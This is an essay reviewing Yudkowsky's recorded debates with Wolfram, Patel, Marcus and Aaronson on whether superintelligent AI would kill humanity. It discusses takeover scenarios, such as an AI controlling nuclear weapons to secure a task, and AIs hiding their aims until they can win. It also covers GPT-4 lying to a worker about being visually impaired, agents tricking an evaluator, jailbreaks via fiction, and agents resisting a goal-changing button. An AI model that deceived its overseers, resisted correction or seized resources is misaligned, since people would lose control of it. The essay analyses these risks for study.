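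A mechanical account of the hiker is also true, as is a list of every operation Stockfish performs, but only the description "it is trying to win" lets anyone predict how Stockfish's game will end. Wolfram's own theory gives a reason to keep such descriptions. If a system's details are irreducible, the few facts that can be known about it in advance are valuable, and its goal may be one of them, like the 110 at the start of every row in Rule 30.

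His question about behaviour is harder to dismiss. A chatbot that is polite in every test might be steering towards politeness or towards passing tests, and the test results would be the same either way. This is a real difficulty for alignment researchers, but it is not reassuring, because being unable to identify a system's goal does not show that it has none.

Wolfram also pressed Yudkowsky to say exactly how humanity would die. Yudkowsky replied that it might come with GPT-7 or GPT-14, but he couldn't say which. He then argued that a program trained only to predict text would end up with aims beyond prediction. Predicting the next move in a grandmaster's game, for example, is easier for a system that can work out good moves, so training it to predict can also give it the ability to plan. The goals the system then plans towards need not match what the training rewarded.

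One LessWrong commenter remembered Yudkowsky complaining near the end that he was telling Wolfram the forest was on fire, and Wolfram was replying that they must first define fire. Yudkowsky had used fire to make a similar point in 2018, in the Harris interview that MIRI transcribed, where he recommended pointing at the hot bright stuff before theorising about what it is. He does not seem to regret the time he spent on definitions with Wolfram, though. He said afterwards that he had been glad to explain exactly what it means to claim that something is trying for a goal, because the subject doesn't usually come up. In a later interview quoted in *Foyle's Shortform*, he named the same subject as the sticking point for some people, who think of AI as "a more powerful toaster oven".

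### Is a random goal lethal?

In the last hour and a half, Wolfram moved much closer to Yudkowsky's position, drawing on his own research. He said he had recently studied machine learning closely and found that trained systems tend to meet their objective by surprising and incomprehensible means. *Stephen Wolfram told me the universe's source code*, a newsletter on a different interview, describes his explanation that evolution and neural networks both "mine" solutions instead of engineering them. In his account, they use odd lumps of computation that happen to fit together, like a builder making a wall from whatever stones are lying about.

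Such a wall works, but nobody chose the shapes of its stones. This led Wolfram to the idea that small quirks of training could leave an AI with at least one goal its makers never intended. According to the LessWrong reviewer, the two men were finally discussing the same problem at this point, and the idea is a large part of what Yudkowsky means when he says that alignment is hard.

Wolfram then asked whether a goal picked at random from all possible goals would be lethal. His intuition came from mollusk shells. He had argued in *A New Kind of Science* that real shells take nearly all the shapes a simple growth rule can produce, so almost any shape is good enough for some animal. He suggested that AIs with every sort of goal might fill the world in the same way, each finding its own place.

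The mollusk comparison leaves out differences in power. No mollusk can take over the sea, because its neighbours are about as capable as it is. Yudkowsky's answer relies on instrumental convergence, under which a capable agent's goal matters less than how much of the world the agent would use to pursue it. He has also argued elsewhere that having a variety of goals does not help. Bill Gates wants many things, but he isn't going to give you a billion dollars. Similarly, an agent with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as an agent with one would.

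The risk also depends on how many ASIs there are. If only one unintended goal in ten would be lethal in the hands of an ASI, a single ASI with one such goal would be fairly unlikely to kill everyone. But with ten ASIs whose goals are drawn independently, the chance that at least one goal is lethal is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and with 22 it passes 90%. So even if Wolfram is right that the average goal is harmless, Yudkowsky could still be right that ASI would kill everyone. However, the draws might not be independent, and ASIs with harmless goals might restrain the others.

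The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody has a way to measure the real one. Readers of the LessWrong review tried to reason it out for Yudkowsky's example of copying a strawberry cell for cell, which he thinks no one could get an AI to do safely. The reviewer did not see why such a small task would make an AI go to extremes. One reader answered that the task needs decades of progress in materials and nanotechnology, so the AI has to be sure that a nuclear war won't interrupt the work. The reviewer replied that disabling the world's nuclear weapons would be easier than conquering the world. The reader said governments could repair the weapons, build new ones from their uranium stockpiles, or mine more uranium. To rule out nuclear war for good, the AI would have to watch or control all of this activity, and an AI able to do that would already have more or less taken over.

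That argument depends on the words "to be sure". An AI satisfied with a 95% chance of success could leave the missiles alone and just make the strawberry. So the dispute is about whether training produces agents that accept good odds or, as the strawberry example assumes, agents that keep trying to improve them.

Wolfram was unconvinced at the end. He accepted that unintended goals were likely but had no intuition that combining a goal with great intelligence leads to extinction. Because they did not share that intuition, he advised Yudkowsky to make his rough calculations more rigorous. The LessWrong reviewer found this exasperating, because Yudkowsky had been trying to build that intuition for three hours. But the advice was good, because Wolfram, a physicist, had granted the premises and still couldn't see how the conclusion followed. That points to a missing step in the argument, and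 the strawberry discussion suggests where it is.

### Reactions

Yudkowsky called it "a fine conversation" and said he was glad it had happened. He also wanted to talk to a well-known scientist with different priorities. That scientist would take for granted that the possible death of everyone on Earth is a big deal, and would press him on why credible people such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believe it could happen. In the Wolfram conversation, the chapter on experts' estimates of the risk lasted under four minutes.

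The LessWrong reviewer was "incredibly frustrated" for the first hour, when Wolfram kept raising points that Yudkowsky had written about at length in 2008, but enjoyed the later hours. Bill Benzon's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) was also mixed. He found the conversation too long and rambling to recommend and thought someone could write up its substance in about 2,000 words. But he had expected the two to talk past each other, and he credited them with working hard to understand one another and succeeding by the fourth hour. He also noted Wolfram's remark that he had long been used to computers smarter than himself and regards the universe as smarter too, which may explain Wolfram's calm.

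Other listeners were harsher. One thought Wolfram was being deliberately obtuse, and another faulted each man for not noticing how the other would interpret his words. Nearly all of these listeners read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's arguments are common knowledge, so their impatience with the early questions is weak evidence of how a newcomer would have heard them.

Wolfram had a defender there, who had spent at least ten hours studying his ideas. The defender explained that, in Wolfram's view, how much an agent can predict depends on how fast it computes compared with its surroundings, and agents of different speeds will find different concepts useful. A single scale of general intelligence then looks odd, because each mind models some things well and others poorly. The defender admitted that, for the first two hours, this way of thinking had kept Wolfram away from any question about what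 people ought to do. Wolfram's view is a fair objection to claims that one mind surpasses another at everything. But humans keep chimpanzees in zoos even though the two species also find different concepts useful.

Readers of an AI newsletter on LessWrong also argued about preparation. One said that anyone about to talk with a specialist in public for four hours should at least skim the titles and summaries of that person's main writings, or have a chatbot summarise them. Wolfram could then have answered many of his own questions beforehand. Another replied that such a rule would mean fewer conversations, and that many viewers gain more from watching Wolfram think a problem through for the first time than from hearing two well-read people skip the basics. Each has a point about a different part of the recording. Newcomers are likely to share Wolfram's doubts about "wanting" and can learn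 from hearing him work through them, but it is harder to say who gained from the digressions into fundamental physics.

### Wolfram's statements since

One commenter found it useful to see Wolfram encounter the arguments fresh. Near the end, Wolfram had said that he could not process much of the discussion in real time, and the commenter expected him to think it over slowly afterward. The commenter gave a 20% chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose further frontier AI research within 18 months, by about May 2026, and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic. That left a 74% chance that Wolfram would fall silent or stay curious and uncommitted.

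By October 2025, Wolfram was expressing a different doubt from the one he had at the end of the conversation. He called the large language model a "wild animal" that people had discovered in 2022 and now had to harness, and said there was little evidence that the animal itself would get far stronger or smarter. He did not expect a trillion dollars to produce an "AGI miracle", meaning an AI that suddenly does everything humans do. He again cited irreducibility, arguing that much of science and mathematics requires working through steps that nobody can skip, and that a network that computed this way would be hard to train because its trainers could not tell which adjustment would improve the result.

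If that were right, the question of lethal goals would hardly arise, since there would be no ASI to have them. But Todd compared forecasts with results and found that even experts had underestimated AI progress, and Wolfram may well be doing the same. That wouldn't disprove irreducibility, which means only that some things have no shortcut. An AI could go a long way using the shortcuts that do exist.

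Wolfram was equally doubtful about a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated pictures. In his *Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript* (2026), he called the idea "a slippery and hopeless slope" and asked whether removing red eyes from a photograph would count.

The commenter's forecast period ended in May 2026, the month of Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 15 2026 Transcript* (2026). A viewer asked him what would happen to science once AI generates knowledge faster than people can absorb it. He said that human understanding was the bottleneck and had long been so, and that AI could help condense the data or simply add to it. He mentioned mostly AI-written material from his own institute, some of it interesting, some useless, and all of it hard to read. He described AI as a tool with quirks, much as he had before he met Yudkowsky, and the outcome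 the commenter thought most likely seems to have happened.

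## Conversations with Dwarkesh Patel, Gary Marcus, Scott Aaronson and others

Dwarkesh Patel, who moderated the Hotz debate months later, interviewed Yudkowsky on 30 March 2023, the day after the *Time* article appeared. Patel looked for reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and said that any one of them, if true, would make extinction much less likely. Most of them concerned whether training will give an AI goals that people can live with, a question Hotz mostly did not address.

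### What evolution shows about goals

Yudkowsky's main evidence is that natural selection favoured only the spread of genes but produced people who use condoms. Patel thought the same evidence was grounds for hope. Humans now live far outside the conditions they evolved in, yet most still want and have children and care for their relatives. He said that if an AI ended up no further from its training than humans are from theirs, the result might even be a very good world.

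Yudkowsky replied that people have kept their genes only because nobody has offered them a better way to get what they want. He imagined offering parents a substitute for DNA that would make their child healthier, smarter and happier. The substitute would rewrite all the genetic information, so anyone who cared about their genes would refuse. Patel said he would accept but most people would not. Yudkowsky added that people can already fill jars with copies of their DNA, but nobody does.

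Patel wanted to judge by what people do now rather than by how they might respond to a hypothetical offer. Yudkowsky replied that by the same reasoning 2024 would never arrive, and told him to look at the mechanism. A carpentry test identifies good carpenters when nobody has studied for it, but if people are paid for high scores, they will study the test until the scores no longer track carpentry skill. He expects that as people gain options, what they want will similarly diverge from what spreads their genes.

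Birth rates partly support both Patel and Yudkowsky. The United Nations estimates that women had about five children each in the 1960s and now have a little over two, although they are much richer. But the world's population has more than doubled since then, so people have so far spread their genes very well without caring about them. Patel is right about the present, and Yudkowsky's case depends on choices that nobody has yet had to make.

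Patel also argued that AI developers have advantages over evolution because they can watch a system as they train it and correct bad behaviour early. He said that life in ancestral tribes rewarded seeking power, while training a chatbot mostly does not. He also argued that a system that only pretends to be helpful has to be more complicated than one that is helpful, so training should favour the helpful one. Yudkowsky answered the point about power with instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for most goals. He answered the point about simplicity by saying that very little information enters the genome in each generation, so evolution favours simple mechanisms far more strongly than gradient descent does. If simplicity were enough to make a system want exactly what its training rewarded, he argued, evolution should have produced creatures that want exactly what they were selected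 for.

Near the end, Patel argued that humans became intelligent without any built-in concern for spruce trees, yet spruces still exist. Yudkowsky replied that they would last only if some people specifically wanted them to, and asked what an AI's fondness for humans might look like. He said it might keep people in their ancestral state, still dying of cancer and old age, or decide that bacteria were an equally good example of old-fashioned life. Patel conceded the exchange to Yudkowsky. But people kept in their ancestral state would not be extinct, so only the bacteria example addresses Patel's point about survival.

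### Actors and lottery tickets

Patel expected language models to have something like human psychology because they learn from human writing. Yudkowsky replied that an actress who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer does not turn into Buffy. He said a model learns to predict everyone on the internet and to switch between them within a sentence or two, which no human can do. When Patel suggested that a model's motives might be an average of human ones, Yudkowsky said that predicting every chess player in a database is very different from being an average player.

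Yudkowsky also drew on his childhood as an Orthodox Jew, when he learned to give the right answers while hating most of the religion. Patel pointed out that most children brought up in a religion keep it. Yudkowsky said that surviving religions are the ones that suit human children, and that a religion designed by aliens would lose many more children.

Patel asked whether training on human text at least improved the odds. Yudkowsky said it improved them perhaps tenfold, but they started so close to zero that they were still close to zero. He defended that low starting point by comparing it to a lottery. Someone who says "either I win or I don't, so it's 50–50" divides his uncertainty between two outcomes when he should divide it among all the tickets. Yudkowsky divides his among everything an AI might want, and very few of those things require living people. Patel objected that developers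 know what they train a model on and what they reward, so its goals are not chosen at random.

The lottery comparison shows that 50% is not a natural default, but it doesn't justify 99% either, because a lottery's odds come from counting tickets, and nobody can count the goals that a given kind of training produces. Yudkowsky partly admitted this when he said that aliens who had watched 10,000 species build AI could predict the results much more narrowly than he can.

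Yudkowsky also described how he might turn out to be wrong. Developers could train a model to recognise people being kind and arguing validly, filter its training data to keep those examples, and strengthen the same character in the model until it was no longer an act. The idea resembled a hope he had held in 2003. He thought the people now running AI companies would not try it, and Patel wondered why Yudkowsky did not give such a reasonable-sounding idea even a 1% chance.

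Patel was also bothered that Yudkowsky's theory let him predict the end of the world so confidently but predicted so little before it. Yudkowsky answered that the end is easier to predict than the path. He and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had searched hard for a forecast they disagreed on, and found one in whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% and Christiano at 8%, and Yudkowsky expected to lose. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. This favours Yudkowsky on the speed of progress, but only slightly, because both men had thought it unlikely, and it isn't evidence about alignment.

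### Could AIs do the alignment research?

Patel's most practical hope was that AIs of roughly human ability could work out how to align their successors. People would only have to check the work, and in most fields checking an answer is easier than finding it. Yudkowsky agreed that this is true in most fields. For example, a laboratory can test an AI's prediction of a protein's shape by measuring the protein. But he argued that nobody can safely test a claim that a method will work on a superintelligence. Every early prediction might come true while the system is too weak to hurt anyone, and the method might first fail when the system is able to kill people.

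Yudkowsky gave his own field as an example. After ten years of trying, people still couldn't decide whether he or Christiano was right about alignment, even though both men were human and, he believed, honest, and an AI might be neither. Patel suggested asking the AI for a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky said that anyone able to state the theorem would have almost finished the job, and that if the AI chose the theorem, people would have to trust its account of what the theorem meant.

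Patel then brought up Robert Oppenheimer, a brilliant man who built the bomb he was asked to build without secretly pursuing another aim. Yudkowsky thought that Oppenheimer had other wishes but no way to fulfill them through the bomb. Nobody can design an atom bomb that destroys the world and gives its designer the Moon, but an AI asked to design a superintelligence might be able to design one that destroys the world and gives the AI what it wants.

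Patel also proposed publishing an AI's plan and inviting everyone to look for flaws. Yudkowsky said that alignment researchers already worked this way, and that he had watched the field fail to thrive for twenty years. He doubted that people could reliably vote such plans up or down, because an AI rewarded for their approval would learn which arguments fool them. He said an AI would find out how to fool him too if developers kept making it smarter until he approved of its ideas.

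Yudkowsky made an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because people can see whether its results are good. He suggested offering $100 billion in prizes to draw young physicists into the field, and reconsidering smarter AI only after they had won the money. This exception narrows the dispute, because even on his terms, an AI that helped explain how models work would be doing alignment research that people could check. People would still have to judge whether a method that works on weak models will work on a superintelligence.

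Patel expected AIs to stay near human ability for a while. He thought that during this period people could keep them in check much as they do clever humans, and each version could help align the next. Yudkowsky allowed that there might be a year like that, but asked how anyone would use it to stop the next generation of AIs from killing them. Patel's plan works only if people can tell whether each new version really is better aligned.

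Yudkowsky preferred using a narrow AI, trained on biology rather than the internet, to make humans intelligent enough to solve alignment themselves. He put the chance that this would work technically above 10%. He gave at best even odds that governments would shut down other AI development, and at best even odds that they would then follow such a plan. Multiplying 10%, 50% and 50% gives 2.5%, but he warned against multiplying stages like this because it can make almost anything look impossible.

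### The round table with Marcus and Aaronson

In July 2023, Coleman Hughes hosted Yudkowsky, Gary Marcus and Scott Aaronson on a 90-minute episode of his podcast, *Conversations with Coleman*. Aaronson was on leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He guessed that Hughes had wanted three people with very different views who all accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong.

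| | How likely is catastrophe? | What he feared | What he wanted done |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky** | Extinction is almost certain if superhuman AI comes from present methods | A superintelligence built anywhere in the world | A treaty that puts AI chips in monitored data centres and bans training beyond GPT-4's level, backed by force |
| **Marcus** | Extinction is not particularly likely, but lesser catastrophes are a real risk | Mediocre AI with too much power, leading for example to accidental nuclear war | An international AI agency, treaties drafted in advance, and research on alternatives to language models |
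| **Aaronson** | Catastrophe is possible, including extinction, but the uncertainty is enormous | Causing one catastrophe while trying to prevent another | More alignment research, and tests agreed in advance that would stop a dangerous release |

Neither Marcus nor Aaronson gave a percentage. Marcus thought it would be hard to kill everybody, since some people live in Antarctica and some would survive any given disease. That is a good argument about a single accident or epidemic, but a weaker one about an AI that stays active afterwards, such as the one Yudkowsky had already mentioned, which builds so many power plants that the Earth's surface becomes too hot for people.

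Marcus also asked why a brilliant machine would set out to annihilate anyone, and why developers couldn't simply program it not to. "We don't know how," Yudkowsky said, and Marcus agreed that nobody does yet. Marcus thought the outcome depended on whether researchers would learn to build in such rules before machines became that capable. He believed there was time, but Yudkowsky, who had been working on the problem for two decades, disagreed.

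Aaronson said that if humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, "then I think that we're screwed". Marcus and Yudkowsky agreed, but Aaronson and Marcus doubted that there would be only one attempt. Hughes suggested that the first dangerous AI might be able to kill five people at most, and that society would respond before a worse one came along. Yudkowsky compared this to handing someone five dollars, seeing that he doesn't steal it, and then trusting him with a billion. Aaronson replied that people who steal a billion dollars have usually been dishonest before. Yudkowsky answered that an AI clever enough to win would know not to reveal itself early.

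Aaronson wanted to catch such an AI with "warning bells". He described Berkeley research that found internal signs of what a language model took to be true, even after it had been trained to lie. He also described pre-release tests in which GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, an "are you human?" puzzle, by claiming to be visually impaired. Yudkowsky expected such a lie detector to go off one day, and asked what anyone would do next. He predicted that companies would keep building for fear of falling behind China, and Marcus shared that fear. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents tricked an evaluator but gave themselves away long before they could threaten humanity, as Aaronson had hoped. Companies still went on building stronger models, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

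Marcus proposed his own stopping point. He argued that people could rig GPT-4 to behave maliciously, so perhaps nobody should build GPT-5 or GPT-6 until they could control the rigged versions. Yudkowsky objected that a smarter AI could pass this test by telling its examiners what they wanted to hear. Marcus agreed that passing would prove little, but thought failing should be enough reason to wait. OpenAI has since released both GPT-5 and GPT-6.

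Marcus was closer to Yudkowsky than to Aaronson in his view of current methods for making chatbots behave. Developers have people rate a chatbot's answers and train the model towards the ones the raters like. Marcus called the resulting morality a fig leaf, because users could still get bomb-making instructions by asking for a scene in a play. Aaronson regarded it as an open question how far such training carries over to new situations. Yudkowsky expected developers to fix failures like the bomb-making one, since any sufficiently smart model can learn what its operators want, but he doubted that the model would care about what they want.

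Marcus concluded that language models would not lead to a solution to alignment and that researchers should look for systems with explicit rules. Aaronson, by contrast, thought powerful models helped alignment research by giving it real systems to study. He had known Yudkowsky's views since about 2006 but before then had not seen any research that could make progress on the problem. He said that scientists facing a problem that is too hard solve a smaller one first.

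Yudkowsky said that MIRI had tried this. One of the small problems it worked on was to design an agent whose goal changes when someone presses a button, and which neither prevents the press nor tries to bring it about. The agent must also build the button into any copy it makes of itself. An agent normally has a reason to protect its current goal, but if its designers offset this by making the change too rewarding, it has a reason to press the button. The problem was still unsolved in 2023. Yudkowsky doubted that research could advance fast enough, and wanted researchers to work on models at GPT-4's level and not build more capable ones.

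### How listeners judged the conversations

One listener found the Patel interview a quicker way to learn Yudkowsky's views than reading his posts, but wanted to see him face better-informed opponents, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Another liked the argument about choosing what to be ignorant about. A third wished Yudkowsky had spent the time writing a proper paper, with definitions and references that critics could attack.

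Readers of Aaronson's blog were divided about the round table. One called it among the best conversations on the subject, while another stopped about halfway through and thought podcasts were a poor way to settle complicated questions. A reader who disputed Marcus's claim that GPT-4 never learned chess wrote a post to show that it could play. In the most useful comment, a reader wrote that the main disagreement was over when to sound the alarm. In that reader's view, Yudkowsky thought GPT-4 was reason enough for alarm, Marcus thought it wasn't even on the road to general intelligence, and Aaronson thought careful research could continue.

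A harsher critic compared Yudkowsky's worry to a fear of the dark, found no concrete account of cause and effect in it, and thought people should worry about powerful humans using AI for evil. At the start of the round table, Yudkowsky had given such an account, in which an AI with strange goals takes the space and resources that people need. But it was only a few sentences long, and this listener evidently missed it.

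Complaints about Yudkowsky's manner were mostly about its effect on audiences new to the subject. One admirer of the Patel interview thought he had done relatively well but needed help with public relations, because the public and policymakers have different norms from his usual readers. Another was "extremely happy" with the episode but had a major concern about how he was running his publicity campaign. Much in the interview justifies these complaints. Yudkowsky called the people racing to build AI "disaster monkeys", and he cut off Patel's second closing argument with a joking "Wrong" before hearing it.

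To show Patel that an AI could get a trap past its human checkers, Yudkowsky said he could have done it himself using "logical decision theory", his own technical work on how agents should choose. Patel said he couldn't evaluate this and moved on. Yudkowsky's point was simply that anyone can fall for a trick that relies on something they have never heard of, and a con artist would have been a better example. He was more careful with Hughes's audience. He told them they need not share his certainty, and asked only that they not treat it as a "weird anomaly" in someone who had studied the problem for twenty years.
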